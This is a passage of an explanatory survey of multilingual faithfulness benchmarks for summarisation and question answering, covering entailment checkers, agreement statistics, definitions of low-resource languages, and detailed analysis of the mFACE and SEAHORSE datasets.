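# Multilingual faithfulness benchmarks for summarisation and question answering, and the languages they leave out

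## What faithfulness means and when a language counts as low-resource

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often write text that should be based on another text. They condense a news article into two sentences, or they answer a question from passages that a search system has retrieved, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In both tasks, a model can write something fluent that the source does not support. A faithfulness benchmark is a set of test items for measuring how often that happens, or how well an automatic checker detects it. Most of this work uses English. Thoresen and Smart (2026) point out in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* that the findings therefore may not carry over to languages with less data.

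### Faithful to the source, or true of the world

A text is faithful when its source supports everything in it. A text is factual when everything in it is true of the world, whatever the source contains. Since most sources are mostly right, the two usually coincide. An invented case shows how they separate. Suppose a local newspaper prints this:

> The bridge at Marrow Ferry opened in 1931. It carries two lanes of traffic, and the council will close it for repairs in May.

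A reader asks a model to describe a bridge using only a newspaper article. The bridge opened in 1934, but the article gives a different year. The bridge also has a steel deck, which the article doesn't mention. The model might give any of these answers.

| Answer | Does the article support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| "The bridge carries two lanes of traffic." | Yes | Yes |
| "The bridge opened in 1931." | Yes | No |
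| "The bridge has a steel deck." | No | Yes |

A summary that repeats the article's wrong year passes a faithfulness benchmark, while one that adds the true detail about the steel deck fails. A factuality benchmark reverses both results. It makes sense to penalise the true detail because someone who asks for a summary wants to know what is in the article, and a model that adds facts from memory will sometimes add false ones, which the reader can't tell from the true ones. Awkwardly, a model that silently corrected the year to 1934 would also count as unfaithful, because it would contradict its source.

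*MEMERAG* (Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for RAG answers, defines faithfulness as whether the answer rests on the retrieved passages "regardless of your world knowledge". Thoresen and Smart make the same distinction between faithfulness and factuality. A model that puts the Eiffel Tower in London makes a factuality error whatever its source text says, while a summary of a passage on climate change makes a faithfulness error if it adds a claim absent from the passage. They also count an answer that contradicts itself as unfaithful, so their definition is slightly broader. The popular term "hallucination" covers fluent content with either fault, so a hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing which fault the benchmark counts.

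### Writers, checkers and training data

Some benchmarks score the models that write the summaries or answers. People or an automatic checker review the outputs to get an error rate for each model in each language. Other benchmarks score the checkers by measuring how closely their verdicts match human labels of which outputs are supported, which is called meta-evaluation. A benchmark can also supply data for training new checkers, typically thousands of answers with the unsupported parts marked.

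One dataset may serve several of these purposes in turn. Thoresen and Smart trained checkers on their data and then used them to score five language models. The resulting error rates include the checkers' mistakes, and only human labels in the same language can show how many there are.

One type of checker is an entailment model, also called an NLI model (for "natural language inference"). It is a classifier that takes two pieces of text and estimates whether the second follows from the first, usually with the labels "follows", "contradicts" and "neither". To check a summary, one supplies the article as the first text and a sentence of the summary as the second, and treats the sentence as unsupported unless the label is "follows". The steel deck should be labelled "neither". Thoresen and Smart cite TRUE, a 2022 study by Honovich and colleagues, as finding that off-the-shelf classifiers of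 this kind work well for this task. But they learn from labelled pairs of sentences, and many languages have few or none. The Indian subcontinent has more than forty languages with at least a million speakers each, and *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (Vaidya, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) lists inference test sets in twelve languages from the region.

A judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to decide whether a source supports an answer. It needs no training data of its own and can be used in any language the underlying model can read. However, it returns confident verdicts as readily in a language the model handles poorly as in English. Cruz Blandón and colleagues found that better prompts and stronger models brought judges closer to human labels. They also warn that a judge may rate its own writing too highly, a bias known as self-preference.

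A detector is a model, usually a small one, trained for this single task. Some detectors give one verdict per answer. Others mark words, including the ones Thoresen and Smart settled on, which have 140 million parameters and label every token (a word or piece of a word) as supported or unsupported. Neighbouring flagged tokens form a span, a stretch of the answer that a reader can check. Detectors run quickly and take little compute, but training them requires a lot of labelled text, in this case 4,000 questions per language, each with a correct answer and a falsified one.

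### How test data reaches a new language

Speakers of a language can write its benchmark data themselves. MEMERAG pairs questions that people wrote in their own languages with Wikipedia passages in the same language, and native speakers label the models' answers. Native data comes closest to what users encounter, but it is slow to produce. Labelling 250 English answers took about 25 hours. Scores also aren't directly comparable across languages, because each language has its own questions. A gap between Hindi and French scores may come from the questions rather than the models.

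Translation gives every language the same items and costs much less. *Bridging the Data Gap* (2026) describes a Hindi summarisation dataset derived from XSUM, an English collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. But translated text tends to have simpler syntax and plainer vocabulary than text originally written in the language, a pattern known as translationese. Its topics are also still the ones an English-language newsroom chose to cover. Vaidya and colleagues found fourteen papers that evaluate models in Indian languages, and most of the datasets were direct translations from English. They call this a serious limitation, because a model may score well on such a dataset and still do poorly on tasks that need knowledge of the society. In a faithfulness test, a mistranslated date or negation can also mean that the source no longer supports the answer, which makes the label carried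 over from the English false.

The cheapest method needs no annotators. A language model deliberately adds errors to an answer known to be correct and records what it changed. Thoresen and Smart did this in 215 languages with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. For each answer, their software draws an error intensity between 0 and 1. The average is 0.2, so most errors are subtle, while a value above 0.8 calls for a complete contradiction. The model then alters facts, dates or numbers in the answer and returns the positions of the characters it changed. Any token that overlaps a changed stretch gets the label "unsupported".

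Inserting errors produces labels without anyone having to read the language. The labels are as exact as the model's record of what it changed, but the errors are less realistic. MEMERAG's annotators labelled mistakes that models had made on their own. In Hindi, the most common fault was information that the passages did not contain (14.8% of sentences), about twice as frequent as contradiction (7.1%). A method that mainly alters facts, dates and numbers already in the answer probably gives a detector too few examples of additions like the steel deck.

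### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose an answer set has 100 sentences, of which 10 are unsupported. A detector flags 12 sentences, and 6 of those really are unsupported.

- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 6/12 = 0.50.
- Recall is the share of real errors that the detector catches: 6/10 = 0.60.
- F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here about 0.55.

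The detector's plain accuracy looks far better, at 90%, because it is right about 6 unsupported and 84 supported sentences out of 100. But a detector that never flagged anything would also reach 90% and would be useless, so F1 on the unsupported class is the figure to look for. One detector that Thoresen and Smart tried on German had an accuracy of 0.68 but an F1 of only 0.48 on unsupported tokens.

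In the example, the detector's flags give an error rate of 12%, close to the true 10%, even though half of the flags are wrong, because false alarms and misses happen to roughly cancel out. They may not do so in another language, and Thoresen and Smart caution that false alarms may inflate the rates they report, especially in languages where the training signal is noisier.

### Why agreement figures need care

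All these scores are calculated as if the human labels were correct, so it matters whether two people would give the same labels. For example, two annotators might label 20 sentences as follows.

| | Annotator B: supported | Annotator B: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **Annotator A: supported** | 17 | 1 |
| **Annotator A: unsupported** | 1 | 1 |

They agree on 18 of 20, a raw agreement of 0.90. Some of that would happen by luck, since both of them choose "supported" most of the time. The standard remedy is to subtract the agreement expected by chance and rescale:

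corrected agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Common agreement statistics calculate expected agreement differently. Cohen's kappa uses the agreement expected if each annotator labelled at random but kept their usual share of each label. Each annotator chose "supported" for 18 sentences in 20, so the probability of chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed in 2008, is based on the assumptions that people guess only on hard items and that lopsided labels indicate few hard items. Its chance term is 2 × q × (1 − q), where q is the average share of "supported" labels, which gives 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. AC1 is then (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18), or about 0.88.

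The same 20 sentences therefore yield "moderate" or "excellent" agreement, depending on the formula. If the labels had been balanced, with both annotators marking 9 sentences supported and 9 unsupported, and splitting one each way on the other 2, kappa and AC1 would both have been 0.80. The two differ only when one label is rare, and in faithfulness data "unsupported" is usually the rarer one. Both numbers are correct. AC1 is high because the annotators rarely disagreed. Kappa is lower because both annotators marked only one of the 3 sentences that at least one of them considered unsupported, which should worry a benchmark builder.

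Published figures show the same split between AC1 and kappa. Cruz Blandón and colleagues report an AC1 of 0.93 and a Fleiss' kappa (a relative of Cohen's that allows more than two annotators) of 0.77 for faithfulness labels in English, and 0.89 and 0.70 for Hindi. Anyone comparing two benchmarks has to use the same statistic for both, or the one that reports AC1 will look better simply because of the choice of statistic.

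### Measures of a language's resources

A low-resource language is one with little digital text, labelled data or software, however many people speak it. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) compares Dutch and Somali. By its figures, Dutch has about 29 million native speakers and Somali 18 million, but Dutch had two million Wikipedia articles and Somali 5,500. The two main catalogues of language datasets had 69 entries for Dutch and 2 for Somali.

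They sorted languages into six classes, using the number of entries in those catalogues as a measure of labelled data and the number of Wikipedia pages as a measure of unlabelled text. "NLP" in their title stands for natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.

| Class | What its languages have | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Virtually no digital text | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
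| 1 | Some text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Cherokee, Bhojpuri |
| 2 | A few labelled datasets | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Irish |
| 3 | A strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew |
| 4 | Much text, fewer labelled datasets than class 5 | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
| 5 | Plenty of both | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish |

The classes cover 2,485 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, so most unsupported languages are missing even from class 0. The counts are of datasets, regardless of size, and date from 2020. Even so, later papers use this classification more often than any other.

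A second measure is a language's share of the web. Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose web archive is used to train many language models, uses software to identify each page's main language and publishes the percentages. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares such shares with shares of speakers. English has 42.1% of pages and 18.5% of speakers, while Arabic has 0.7% of pages and 4.1% of speakers. Some researchers classify languages by these shares. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) counts a language as high-resource above 1%, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%.

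The cut-offs are less exact than they appear. The identification software recognises 160 languages, and the rest have no recorded share, however much people write in them. Web share also depends on which language people choose online. Tagalog's share is 0.010%, close to Khmer's 0.009%, and *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, attributes this to the Philippine internet being mostly in English. *M-GATE* departs from the web-share figures in several places. It places Korean (0.84%) and Arabic (0.65%) in the top tier, and Czech (1.15%) and Indonesian (1.10%) in the one below, because AI companies invest more in Korean and Arabic.

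Another measure is the size of a language's Wikipedia, which matters for faithfulness testing because benchmark builders often take their source passages from there. *Which Are the Low-Resource Languages of the Semantic Web?* (2026) calls a language low-resource if it falls in the bottom quarter both for Wikipedia articles and for entries in knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts. Article counts can be misleading. Waray, a Philippine language with about 3.6 million speakers, had 1.27 million articles in October 2026, more than seven times as many as Hindi, but a bot wrote most of them and the edition has around 80 active users.

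Many papers call a language low-resource without using any measure. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reviews 150 papers that use the term and finds no agreed definition. Lack of labelled data was the most common criterion, at 39.8%; others were few speakers, few trained linguists, missing software or political neglect. A language can meet one of these criteria and not another. Cherokee and Kalaallisut (Greenlandic) both belong to class 1. Cherokee is endangered, with about 2,000 speakers, but has fairly good digital tools. Kalaallisut has about 50,000 speakers and support from a state and a school system, but its tools are weaker. More labelled data would help Kalaallisut somewhat but do little for the survival of Cherokee.

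### Hindi, by several measures

Hindi has little online text for its number of speakers. It is the third most spoken language in the world, with roughly 600 million first- and second-language speakers, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint exercise by several government AI institutes. Yet Vaidya and colleagues put it at 0.1967% of Common Crawl and 0.256% of Wikipedia's articles, which places it 62nd among Wikipedia's languages, behind both Urdu and Tamil. German has 1.6% of the world's speakers and 5.7% of web pages, nearly thirty times Hindi's share.

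Even the number of speakers a language has depends on who is counted. India's 2011 census gives 528 million first-language speakers of Hindi, but *Anuvani-LID* (2026), a paper on recognising Indian languages from speech, notes that the census category includes 56 mother tongues. One of them is Bhojpuri, with 50.6 million speakers. *Bridging the Data Gap* gives a much lower figure of over 340 million native Hindi speakers. The grouping matters because a Bhojpuri speaker can appear in the statistics as a speaker of a well-supported language. Joshi and colleagues put Bhojpuri in class 1, while slides on the same classification hosted by ACM IKDD, an Indian data-mining society, list Hindi in class 4.

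Researchers disagree on whether Hindi is low-resource. *Global MMLU* (2024), a set of exam questions in 42 languages, follows the Joshi classes and calls Hindi high-resource. Hindi is medium-resource by the web-share cut-offs in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a study of how well models' confidence matches their accuracy, classes it as low-resource, along with Arabic and Indonesian. Cruz Blandón and colleagues imply that it is low-resource when they describe English, German, Spanish, French and Hindi as a mix of high- and low-resource languages. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025), a study of whether models reason better in English, calls Hindi "typically" low-resource and, in the next sentence, mid-resource compared with Malayalam or Swahili.

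Most of this depends on which languages each group was comparing. Hindi is high-resource compared with other Indian languages but low-resource compared with German. All ten of the models that Vaidya and colleagues identified as built for Indian languages cover Hindi, and it was the only Indian language among the seven that Meta chose besides English for Llama 3.1. So a paper that tests a checker on Hindi and reports success "in low-resource languages" gives readers very little reason to trust that checker in Bhojpuri.

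A place in class 4 does not guarantee good answers either. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested chatbots on questions about current news, so it measured factuality rather than faithfulness. Accuracy was between 88.9% and 91.3% for five of the six regions and 79.3% for Hindi, where every model did worst. The models wrote fluent Hindi and reasoned competently in it, so the study suggests retrieval as the cause, for example poor web indexing of pages in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. The mix of topics also explains part of the gap, since more of the Hindi questions were about local news, transport and education, which the chatbots handled worse in every region.

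## mFACE: rating news summaries in 45 languages

Researchers tested the faithfulness of summaries almost entirely in English until *Multilingual Summarization with Factual Consistency Evaluation* (Aharoni, Narayan and colleagues, 2022) extended the work to BBC news in 45 languages. The team trained models to summarise the articles, used an entailment model to make the summaries more faithful, and had 388 people rate the results. Other researchers call the dataset mFACE. It measures faithfulness, not factuality. The 45 languages include Serbian and Chinese twice, once for each script, so there are 43 different languages.

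### Summaries cut from the top of BBC articles

The articles come from XL-Sum, a collection of about a million BBC articles with summaries. BBC articles usually begin with a bold paragraph of one or two sentences, and software stores this paragraph as the summary and the rest as the article (Hasan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2021). The method works in any language the BBC publishes in, though the first release ranged from 301,444 article-summary pairs in English to 1,101 in Scottish Gaelic.

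A journalist writes the opening paragraph as the start of the story, so the paragraphs after it don't need to repeat what it says. Hasan and colleagues had professional annotators check around 250 article-summary pairs in each of ten languages. Almost no summary contradicted its article, but about a third contained something that a reader could not infer from it, from 25% in Arabic to 43% in Spanish. In more than three-quarters of these cases, the addition was small, such as a first name, a job title or the full form of an acronym. One summary mentioned "President-elect Joe Biden" when the article never gave his first name.

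Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025), in *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, used an automatic judge and found the same fault in the English part. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo split each summary into separate facts and check each fact against the article. It found support for 69% of the facts in the BBC's summaries, compared with 85% to 90% for summaries by seven programs. The judge made mistakes, because it found support for only 88% of the facts from a program that just copies two sentences out of the article. But it did not do unusually badly on the BBC's summaries. When it checked the facts from each summary against that same summary, 94% of the BBC's passed, the highest share for any of the eight sources.

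### How imitation teaches a model to add things

A summarisation model trained on such pairs learns to reproduce the journalist's opening one word at a time, predicting each word from the article and the words so far. When the next word is "Joe" and the article doesn't contain it, the model can only improve its prediction by supplying a name from somewhere else. Training therefore rewards adding plausible details just as it rewards reading the article correctly. A large model may have learned the right name from other text, while a weaker one may produce something that only looks like a name.

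In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied XSUM, whose summaries are also the openings of BBC articles. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith would stand for mayor of London. A model's one-sentence summary correctly added the year 2016, which appeared in the BBC's opening but not in the rest of the article. It also misnamed the candidate "Zac Goldwin". More than 70% of the one-sentence summaries in the study contained unsupported content, and over 90% of the additions from outside the article were false.

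Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept true additions, whereas Aharoni and colleagues rejected them. Fewer than 10% of the additions in the 2020 study were true, so the stricter rule probably made little difference at the time.

### An entailment model trained on 15 languages

To find the faulty pairs, Aharoni and colleagues built an entailment model from mT5-XXL, a Google language model trained on web text in 101 languages. They trained it further on two sets of labelled text pairs. ANLI has 162,000 pairs, all in English. From XNLI they used the human-curated part, about 37,000 pairs in 15 languages, and left out a larger machine-translated part. They merged "contradicts" and "neither" into a single label. For each article and summary, the model estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that the summary follows from the article. A summary that scores above 0.5 counts as supported.

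XNLI covers only 12 of the 43 languages in XL-Sum. For the other 31, including Japanese, Hausa and Yoruba, the model had no labelled training pairs and had to rely on what it had learned from other languages. Its accuracy on the XNLI test averaged 90%, ranging from 93.5% in English to 86.3% in Urdu, but that test doesn't measure how well it works in the other 31 languages.

On average across languages, the model classified 41% of the training summaries as supported by their articles, ranging from 28% in Punjabi to 69% in Japanese. Aharoni and colleagues write that only English, Japanese and Nepali exceeded half, but their table also shows Indonesian, Tamil and both forms of Chinese between 50% and 53%.

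These shares are a model's estimates, and outside English they differ a lot from what Hasan and colleagues' annotators found. The model rejected 40% of English summaries, and the annotators rejected 37%. In French, the model rejected 63% and the annotators 27%. In Arabic, the model rejected 55% and the annotators 25%. Aharoni and colleagues accept that the entailment model's errors may explain some of the low figures.

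### Filtering and control markers

mFACE uses the scores in two ways. Filtering deletes every training pair that the entailment model does not count as supported. In most languages this removes over half of the data, and Scottish Gaelic drops from 1,313 pairs (in the newer release of XL-Sum) to 557. The other method keeps all the pairs but puts a marker in front of each article showing whether the pair is supported. The summarisation model learns which kind of summary goes with each marker, and at test time it always receives the "supported" one. However, pairs that the entailment model labelled wrongly stay in the training set.

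Aharoni and colleagues trained three summarisers based on mT5-XXL, each covering all 45 languages: one on the unfiltered pairs, one on the filtered pairs and one on the pairs with markers. For each summariser, they picked two checkpoints (versions saved during training), the one with the highest entailment score on a separate set of articles and the one with the highest ROUGE score.

ROUGE, the standard automatic measure for summaries, counts the words a summary shares with a reference, here the opening of the BBC article. The variant used, ROUGE-L, measures the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. If the reference is "The bridge at Marrow Ferry opened in 1931" and a model writes "The bridge at Marrow Ferry opened in 1934", seven of the eight words match and the score is 0.875. ROUGE doesn't compare the summary with the rest of the article, so it can't show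 which year the article supports.

A French article about a cholera outbreak in Algeria shows the kinds of error involved. It reports 41 confirmed and 88 suspected cases as of Friday, and a second death that the health ministry announced on Saturday.

| Source of the summary | What it reports | What the article supports |
|---|---|---|
| BBC opening | 46 confirmed cases among 139 people in hospital | Neither figure |
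| Unfiltered model | "Several" deaths and 100 suspected cases | Two deaths and 88 suspected cases |
| Model with markers | A rise in cases, and two deaths | All of it |
| Filtered model | A ministry announcement on Saturday of 41 confirmed and 88 suspected cases | The figures, but as Friday's count |

Aharoni and colleagues say the filtered summary has the correct numbers. But it presents Friday's figures as Saturday's news, so a careful rater could fairly mark it as unsupported. Such errors are hard for an entailment model to catch because every word and number in the summary matches something in the article.

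### The human ratings

In each language, raters judged summaries of 100 articles. Each article had seven summaries, six from two checkpoints of each of the three summarisers and one taken from the BBC's own opening, for a total of 31,499 rated pairs. Three people rated each pair. They first read the summary alone and rated how comprehensible it was. Then they saw the article and answered two yes-or-no questions, one on attribution, the paper's word for faithfulness, and one on whether the summary was good. Raters answered yes on attribution if they could accurately put "According to the news article" in front of the whole summary, and no if the article supported only part of it.

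The raters were native speakers of the language they rated and knew English well, since the instructions for all 45 languages were in English. They had to score at least 85% on a 25-question test, and they received feedback in two pilot rounds. About 92% had a university degree. When Aharoni and colleagues could not recruit in a language's home country, they hired native speakers elsewhere. Neither Iran nor Russia is on the list of countries where the raters lived, so the Persian and Russian ratings came from people abroad.

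All raters answered the same questions under one set of instructions, but raters in different languages may not have been equally strict. Aharoni and colleagues say they aimed for high annotator agreement but publish no agreement statistic, which is a serious gap given how hard the task is. *TrueTeacher* (2023), a project on training faithfulness checkers, reports that it first asked crowd workers a similar question about English summaries, but their ratings were so poor that it switched to experienced language researchers.

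Each model's entailment score is the average percentage of its summaries that the entailment model classified as supported, and its attribution score is the share of human ratings that were "yes".

| Summaries | Checkpoint chosen by | Entailment score | Human attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | ROUGE | 64.4 | 0.44 |
| Unfiltered model | Entailment | 67.8 | 0.47 |
| Filtered model | ROUGE | 72.2 | 0.46 |
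| Filtered model | Entailment | 76.5 | 0.52 |
| Model with markers | ROUGE | 72.2 | 0.49 |
| Model with markers | Entailment | 71.4 | 0.47 |
| BBC openings | – | – | 0.31 |

Even the best model's summaries were fully faithful only about half of the time. Their comprehensibility score was 0.86, close to the 0.88 for the BBC's journalists, so readers could not tell from a summary's fluency whether the article supported it.

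The BBC's openings came last for attribution by a wide margin, as expected from how Hasan and colleagues collected them. Hasan and colleagues' annotators found unsupported information in 37% of the English summaries, but the English raters in mFACE answered "no" 70% of the time. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, so the mFACE raters were probably stricter, perhaps because they counted every missing first name. Anyone quoting either error rate needs to know which group of raters produced it.

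### Whether the improvement is real

The headline gain, from 64.4 to 76.5, may overstate the improvement in faithfulness, because mFACE used the same entailment model to select the training data, choose the checkpoint and score the results. A summariser selected this way could learn to write sentences that score well on that model, such as vague ones or ones that copy the article's wording, without a matching gain in faithfulness. The human ratings provide a partial check, because the raters never saw the entailment scores.

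Human ratings also improved, but by less. Attribution rose from 0.44 to 0.52, and the difference between the best filtered model and every other source was statistically significant. However, that comparison changes both the training data and the way of choosing the checkpoint. When both checkpoints were chosen by ROUGE, filtering raised the entailment score by almost 8 points but human attribution by only 0.02. When both were chosen by entailment, the gains were almost 9 points and 0.05. The model with markers also had the same entailment score as the filtered model at the ROUGE checkpoint, but people rated it 0.03 higher. Small differences in the entailment score are therefore a poor guide to which model is more faithful.

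Shorter summaries don't explain much of the difference here, though writing less is an easy way to make fewer mistakes. The best filtered model wrote summaries 0.87 times as long as the BBC's, compared with 0.93 for the unfiltered one. The model with markers wrote the shortest summaries, at 0.81, but people rated them no better than 0.47.

As a control, Aharoni and colleagues also trained a model on a random selection of pairs, equal in number to the filtered set. It scored 69.6, so more than 5 of the 12 points came without using the entailment model. Training on fewer BBC openings seems to help by itself. The checkpoints with the best entailment scores also came much earlier in training than those with the best ROUGE scores (after 3,600 steps instead of 15,000 for the unfiltered model). Both results fit the idea that the summarisers learn from the BBC's journalists to add details, and that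 longer training strengthens this habit. Nobody rated the random model's summaries, so it's unclear how much of the human-rated gain came from filtering by entailment.

The gain was also larger in languages for which XNLI had supplied labelled pairs. Attribution rose from 0.44 to 0.56 in those languages, but only from 0.44 to 0.51 in the others. An entailment model is evidently more useful for cleaning data in languages that already have entailment labels, and these are seldom the languages that most need help.

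### ROUGE, entailment and a learned metric

With so many ratings, Aharoni and colleagues could also measure how closely automatic metrics match human ratings of faithfulness. They used Pearson correlation, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Metric | Correlation with human attribution |
|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.15 |
| Entailment score | 0.36 |
| Metric trained on the human ratings | 0.57 |

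ROUGE was unlikely to measure faithfulness well because it scores similarity to the BBC's openings, which raters found faithful only 31% of the time. A model that reproduced every opening exactly would get a perfect ROUGE score and the lowest attribution score in the study. The filtered model with the best human ratings had a slightly lower ROUGE score than the unfiltered one (33.0 against 33.7).

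ROUGE has a further problem outside English, because it depends on what counts as a word. Arabic and Hebrew express much of their grammar within the word, so one noun can take several forms that ROUGE treats as different words. *Beyond N-Grams* (Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty, 2025) compared ROUGE with human ratings in eight languages. For coherence, the correlation was 0.20 in Chinese and Yoruba and 0.27 in Japanese and Turkish. In Arabic and Hebrew it was −0.25, so summaries that people rated less coherent tended to score higher. Splitting words into smaller pieces before counting raised this to 0.10. mFACE's ROUGE scores already used such pieces, so this flaw doesn't explain the weak correlation of 0.15. Mondshine and colleagues collected ratings of coherence and completeness, not faithfulness, and deliberately damaged a third of the summaries to spread out the scores, so their figures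 aren't directly comparable with mFACE's.

ROUGE scores can't be compared across languages either. Hasan and colleagues got much higher scores in Japanese than in the other languages they tested, and suspected that the software that divides Japanese text into words was the cause.

The learned metric is another version of mT5-XXL, trained on about 90% of the ratings and tested on the rest. Its correlation of 0.57 is the best of the three, but the test was easy. The held-out summaries came from the same seven sources and the same news organisation as the training summaries. The test also pooled all 45 languages, and average ratings varied greatly between them, so a metric could gain a good part of its correlation by learning that Bengali raters usually said yes and Japanese raters usually said no. That would not help anyone pick out the bad summaries in Bengali. Even at face value, a correlation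 of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation in the ratings, and 0.36 for about an eighth.

### Japanese, Hausa and Yoruba

The results for single languages show how far an entailment score can be from human ratings. *TrueTeacher* adds a second measure, ROC-AUC, for an entailment model trained in the same way as Aharoni and colleagues' model and tested on the held-out mFACE ratings in every language. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen supported summary gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unsupported one, so guessing would give 50%. Unlike the share of summaries above 0.5, it doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

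The first three columns of figures below come from Aharoni and colleagues, and the two for model summaries refer to the best filtered model.

| Language | Entailment score | Human attribution | Human attribution, BBC openings | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 81.1 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 90.4 |
| English | 84.4 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 80.2 |
| Japanese | 81.3 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 97.7 |
| Hausa | 72.2 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 69.5 |
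| Yoruba | 75.4 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 69.0 |

Japanese and Bengali have almost the same entailment score, but people accepted 84% of the Bengali summaries and 19% of the Japanese ones. The entailment model still seems to handle Japanese well, since its ROC-AUC of 97.7 is the highest of all 45 languages. It ranks Japanese summaries in nearly the same order as the raters do, but the cut-off of 0.5 is more lenient than the raters were. Either that cut-off is too low for Japanese, or the Japanese raters were exceptionally strict.

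There is some reason to suspect the raters. BBC journalists write openings in much the same way in every language, and Hasan and colleagues found similar kinds of additions throughout, so it would be odd if 61% of the Bengali openings were faithful and only 7% of the Japanese ones. Either way, the attribution figures can't be used to rank languages, and a low figure doesn't prove that models summarise worse in that language.

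In Hausa and Yoruba, moving the cut-off would not fix the problem. A ROC-AUC of about 69 means that the entailment model ranks an unsupported summary above a supported one almost a third of the time. When researchers optimised for the entailment score in Yoruba, it rose from 63.9 for the unfiltered model at its ROUGE checkpoint to 75.4 for the best filtered model, while human attribution fell from 0.42 to 0.38. The fall amounts to about four articles in a hundred and could be chance. But anyone relying on the entailment score alone would have reported a large improvement that Yoruba speakers' ratings did not show.

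All the ROC-AUC figures are rough, because each language has only 70 rated summaries, and in Japanese probably fewer than fifteen of those were supported. The figure for Serbian is 84.2 in Cyrillic script but 39.7 in Latin script, which is worse than guessing. A model might well handle one script better, but the small sample probably explains part of such a large gap within one language. Persian, at 43.5, is also below chance.

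*TrueTeacher* used a large language model to label machine-written summaries in English, French, Spanish and German. Adding these to the entailment pairs used for training improved ROC-AUC in 35 of the 45 languages. In Yoruba it rose from 69.0 to 77.2, although none of the new examples were in Yoruba. Persian and Latin-script Serbian stayed below 50.

Averages over groups of languages hide most of this. Aharoni and colleagues grouped the languages by number of training pairs, and their best model's attribution was 0.53 in the group with the most and 0.55 in the group with the fewest. This is weak evidence that the model does well in low-resource languages, because the smallest group is defined by having fewer than 6,000 BBC articles and includes Korean, which has plenty of text and tools. The raters' strictness also varied too much for a difference of 0.02 to be meaningful.

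### What has dated

All the rated summaries come from BBC journalists or from 2022 models trained on the openings of BBC articles. People now mostly ask general-purpose chatbots for summaries, which have no special training to imitate BBC openings and usually write more. The English programs that Gilhuly and Shahzad tested wrote about two to three times as many words as the BBC. mFACE's attribution rate of 0.52 is therefore weak evidence of how often current models are unfaithful in any language, and a checker that does well on mFACE's short summaries may do worse on a page of text.

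The faults in XL-Sum still matter because researchers continue to use it. *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* (2025) reports ROUGE scores against its openings for Burmese, Oromo, Pashto, Sinhala and Somali, among others. *Optimizing Abstractive Summarization With Fine-Tuned PEGASUS* (2026) calls it a reliable tool for building summarisers. For many of these languages, it was the first public summarisation dataset, so researchers had little choice at first. But a higher ROUGE score on XL-Sum shows only that a model writes more like a BBC journalist, and may mean that it adds more unsupported details.

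The human ratings have stayed useful longer than the models. They include languages such as Kirundi and Tigrinya, for which labelled faithfulness data is very rare, and they cover mistakes that arose naturally in model output. In *SEAHORSE*, Clark, Rijhwani and colleagues (2023) used the ratings to test metrics trained on a larger collection of rated summaries.

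## SEAHORSE, mFACT and HalluVerse-M3: later tests of summaries

mFACE and mFACT are easy to confuse. mFACE consists of summarisation models and people's ratings of their summaries in 45 languages. mFACT comes from a separate project and is a metric, a program that scores how faithful a summary is to its article. It exists in six languages.

Both projects needed examples of supported and unsupported summaries, which were scarce outside English. Later projects obtained them in different ways. SEAHORSE paid people to rate summaries, mFACT translated examples from English, the STEMF method had a language model produce its own examples, and HalluVerse-M3 had a model insert errors into correct texts. None of the four covers more than seven languages.

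### SEAHORSE: six questions about each summary

Clark and colleagues collected ratings of 96,645 summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. That is about three times as many as in mFACE. They chose these languages partly because summarisation datasets already existed in them. The articles are BBC news, stories from other online newspapers and how-to guides from WikiHow. People wrote some of the summaries, and eight versions of three Google models, T5, mT5 and PaLM, generated the rest. A few versions are deliberately weak, such as a small model stopped after 250 training steps, so that the data contains many kinds of mistake.

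Raters answered six questions about each summary:

1. Can you understand it?
2. Is it free of needless repetition?
3. Is it grammatically correct?
4. Does the article support all the information in it?
5. Does it capture the article's main ideas?
6. Is it a concise representation of the article?

SEAHORSE's annotators saw only the summary for the first three questions, then saw the article for the rest. The fourth question, on attribution, measures faithfulness, not factuality.

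Separate questions help to show how a model gets a good score. PaLM had the highest attribution rate, 71%, when given a single example, compared with 69% after training on summaries and 54% for the human-written summaries. But the single-example version often copied the article. In 14% of its summaries, the first fifth was identical to the article's opening. It captured the main ideas only 57% of the time, compared with 71% for the trained version.

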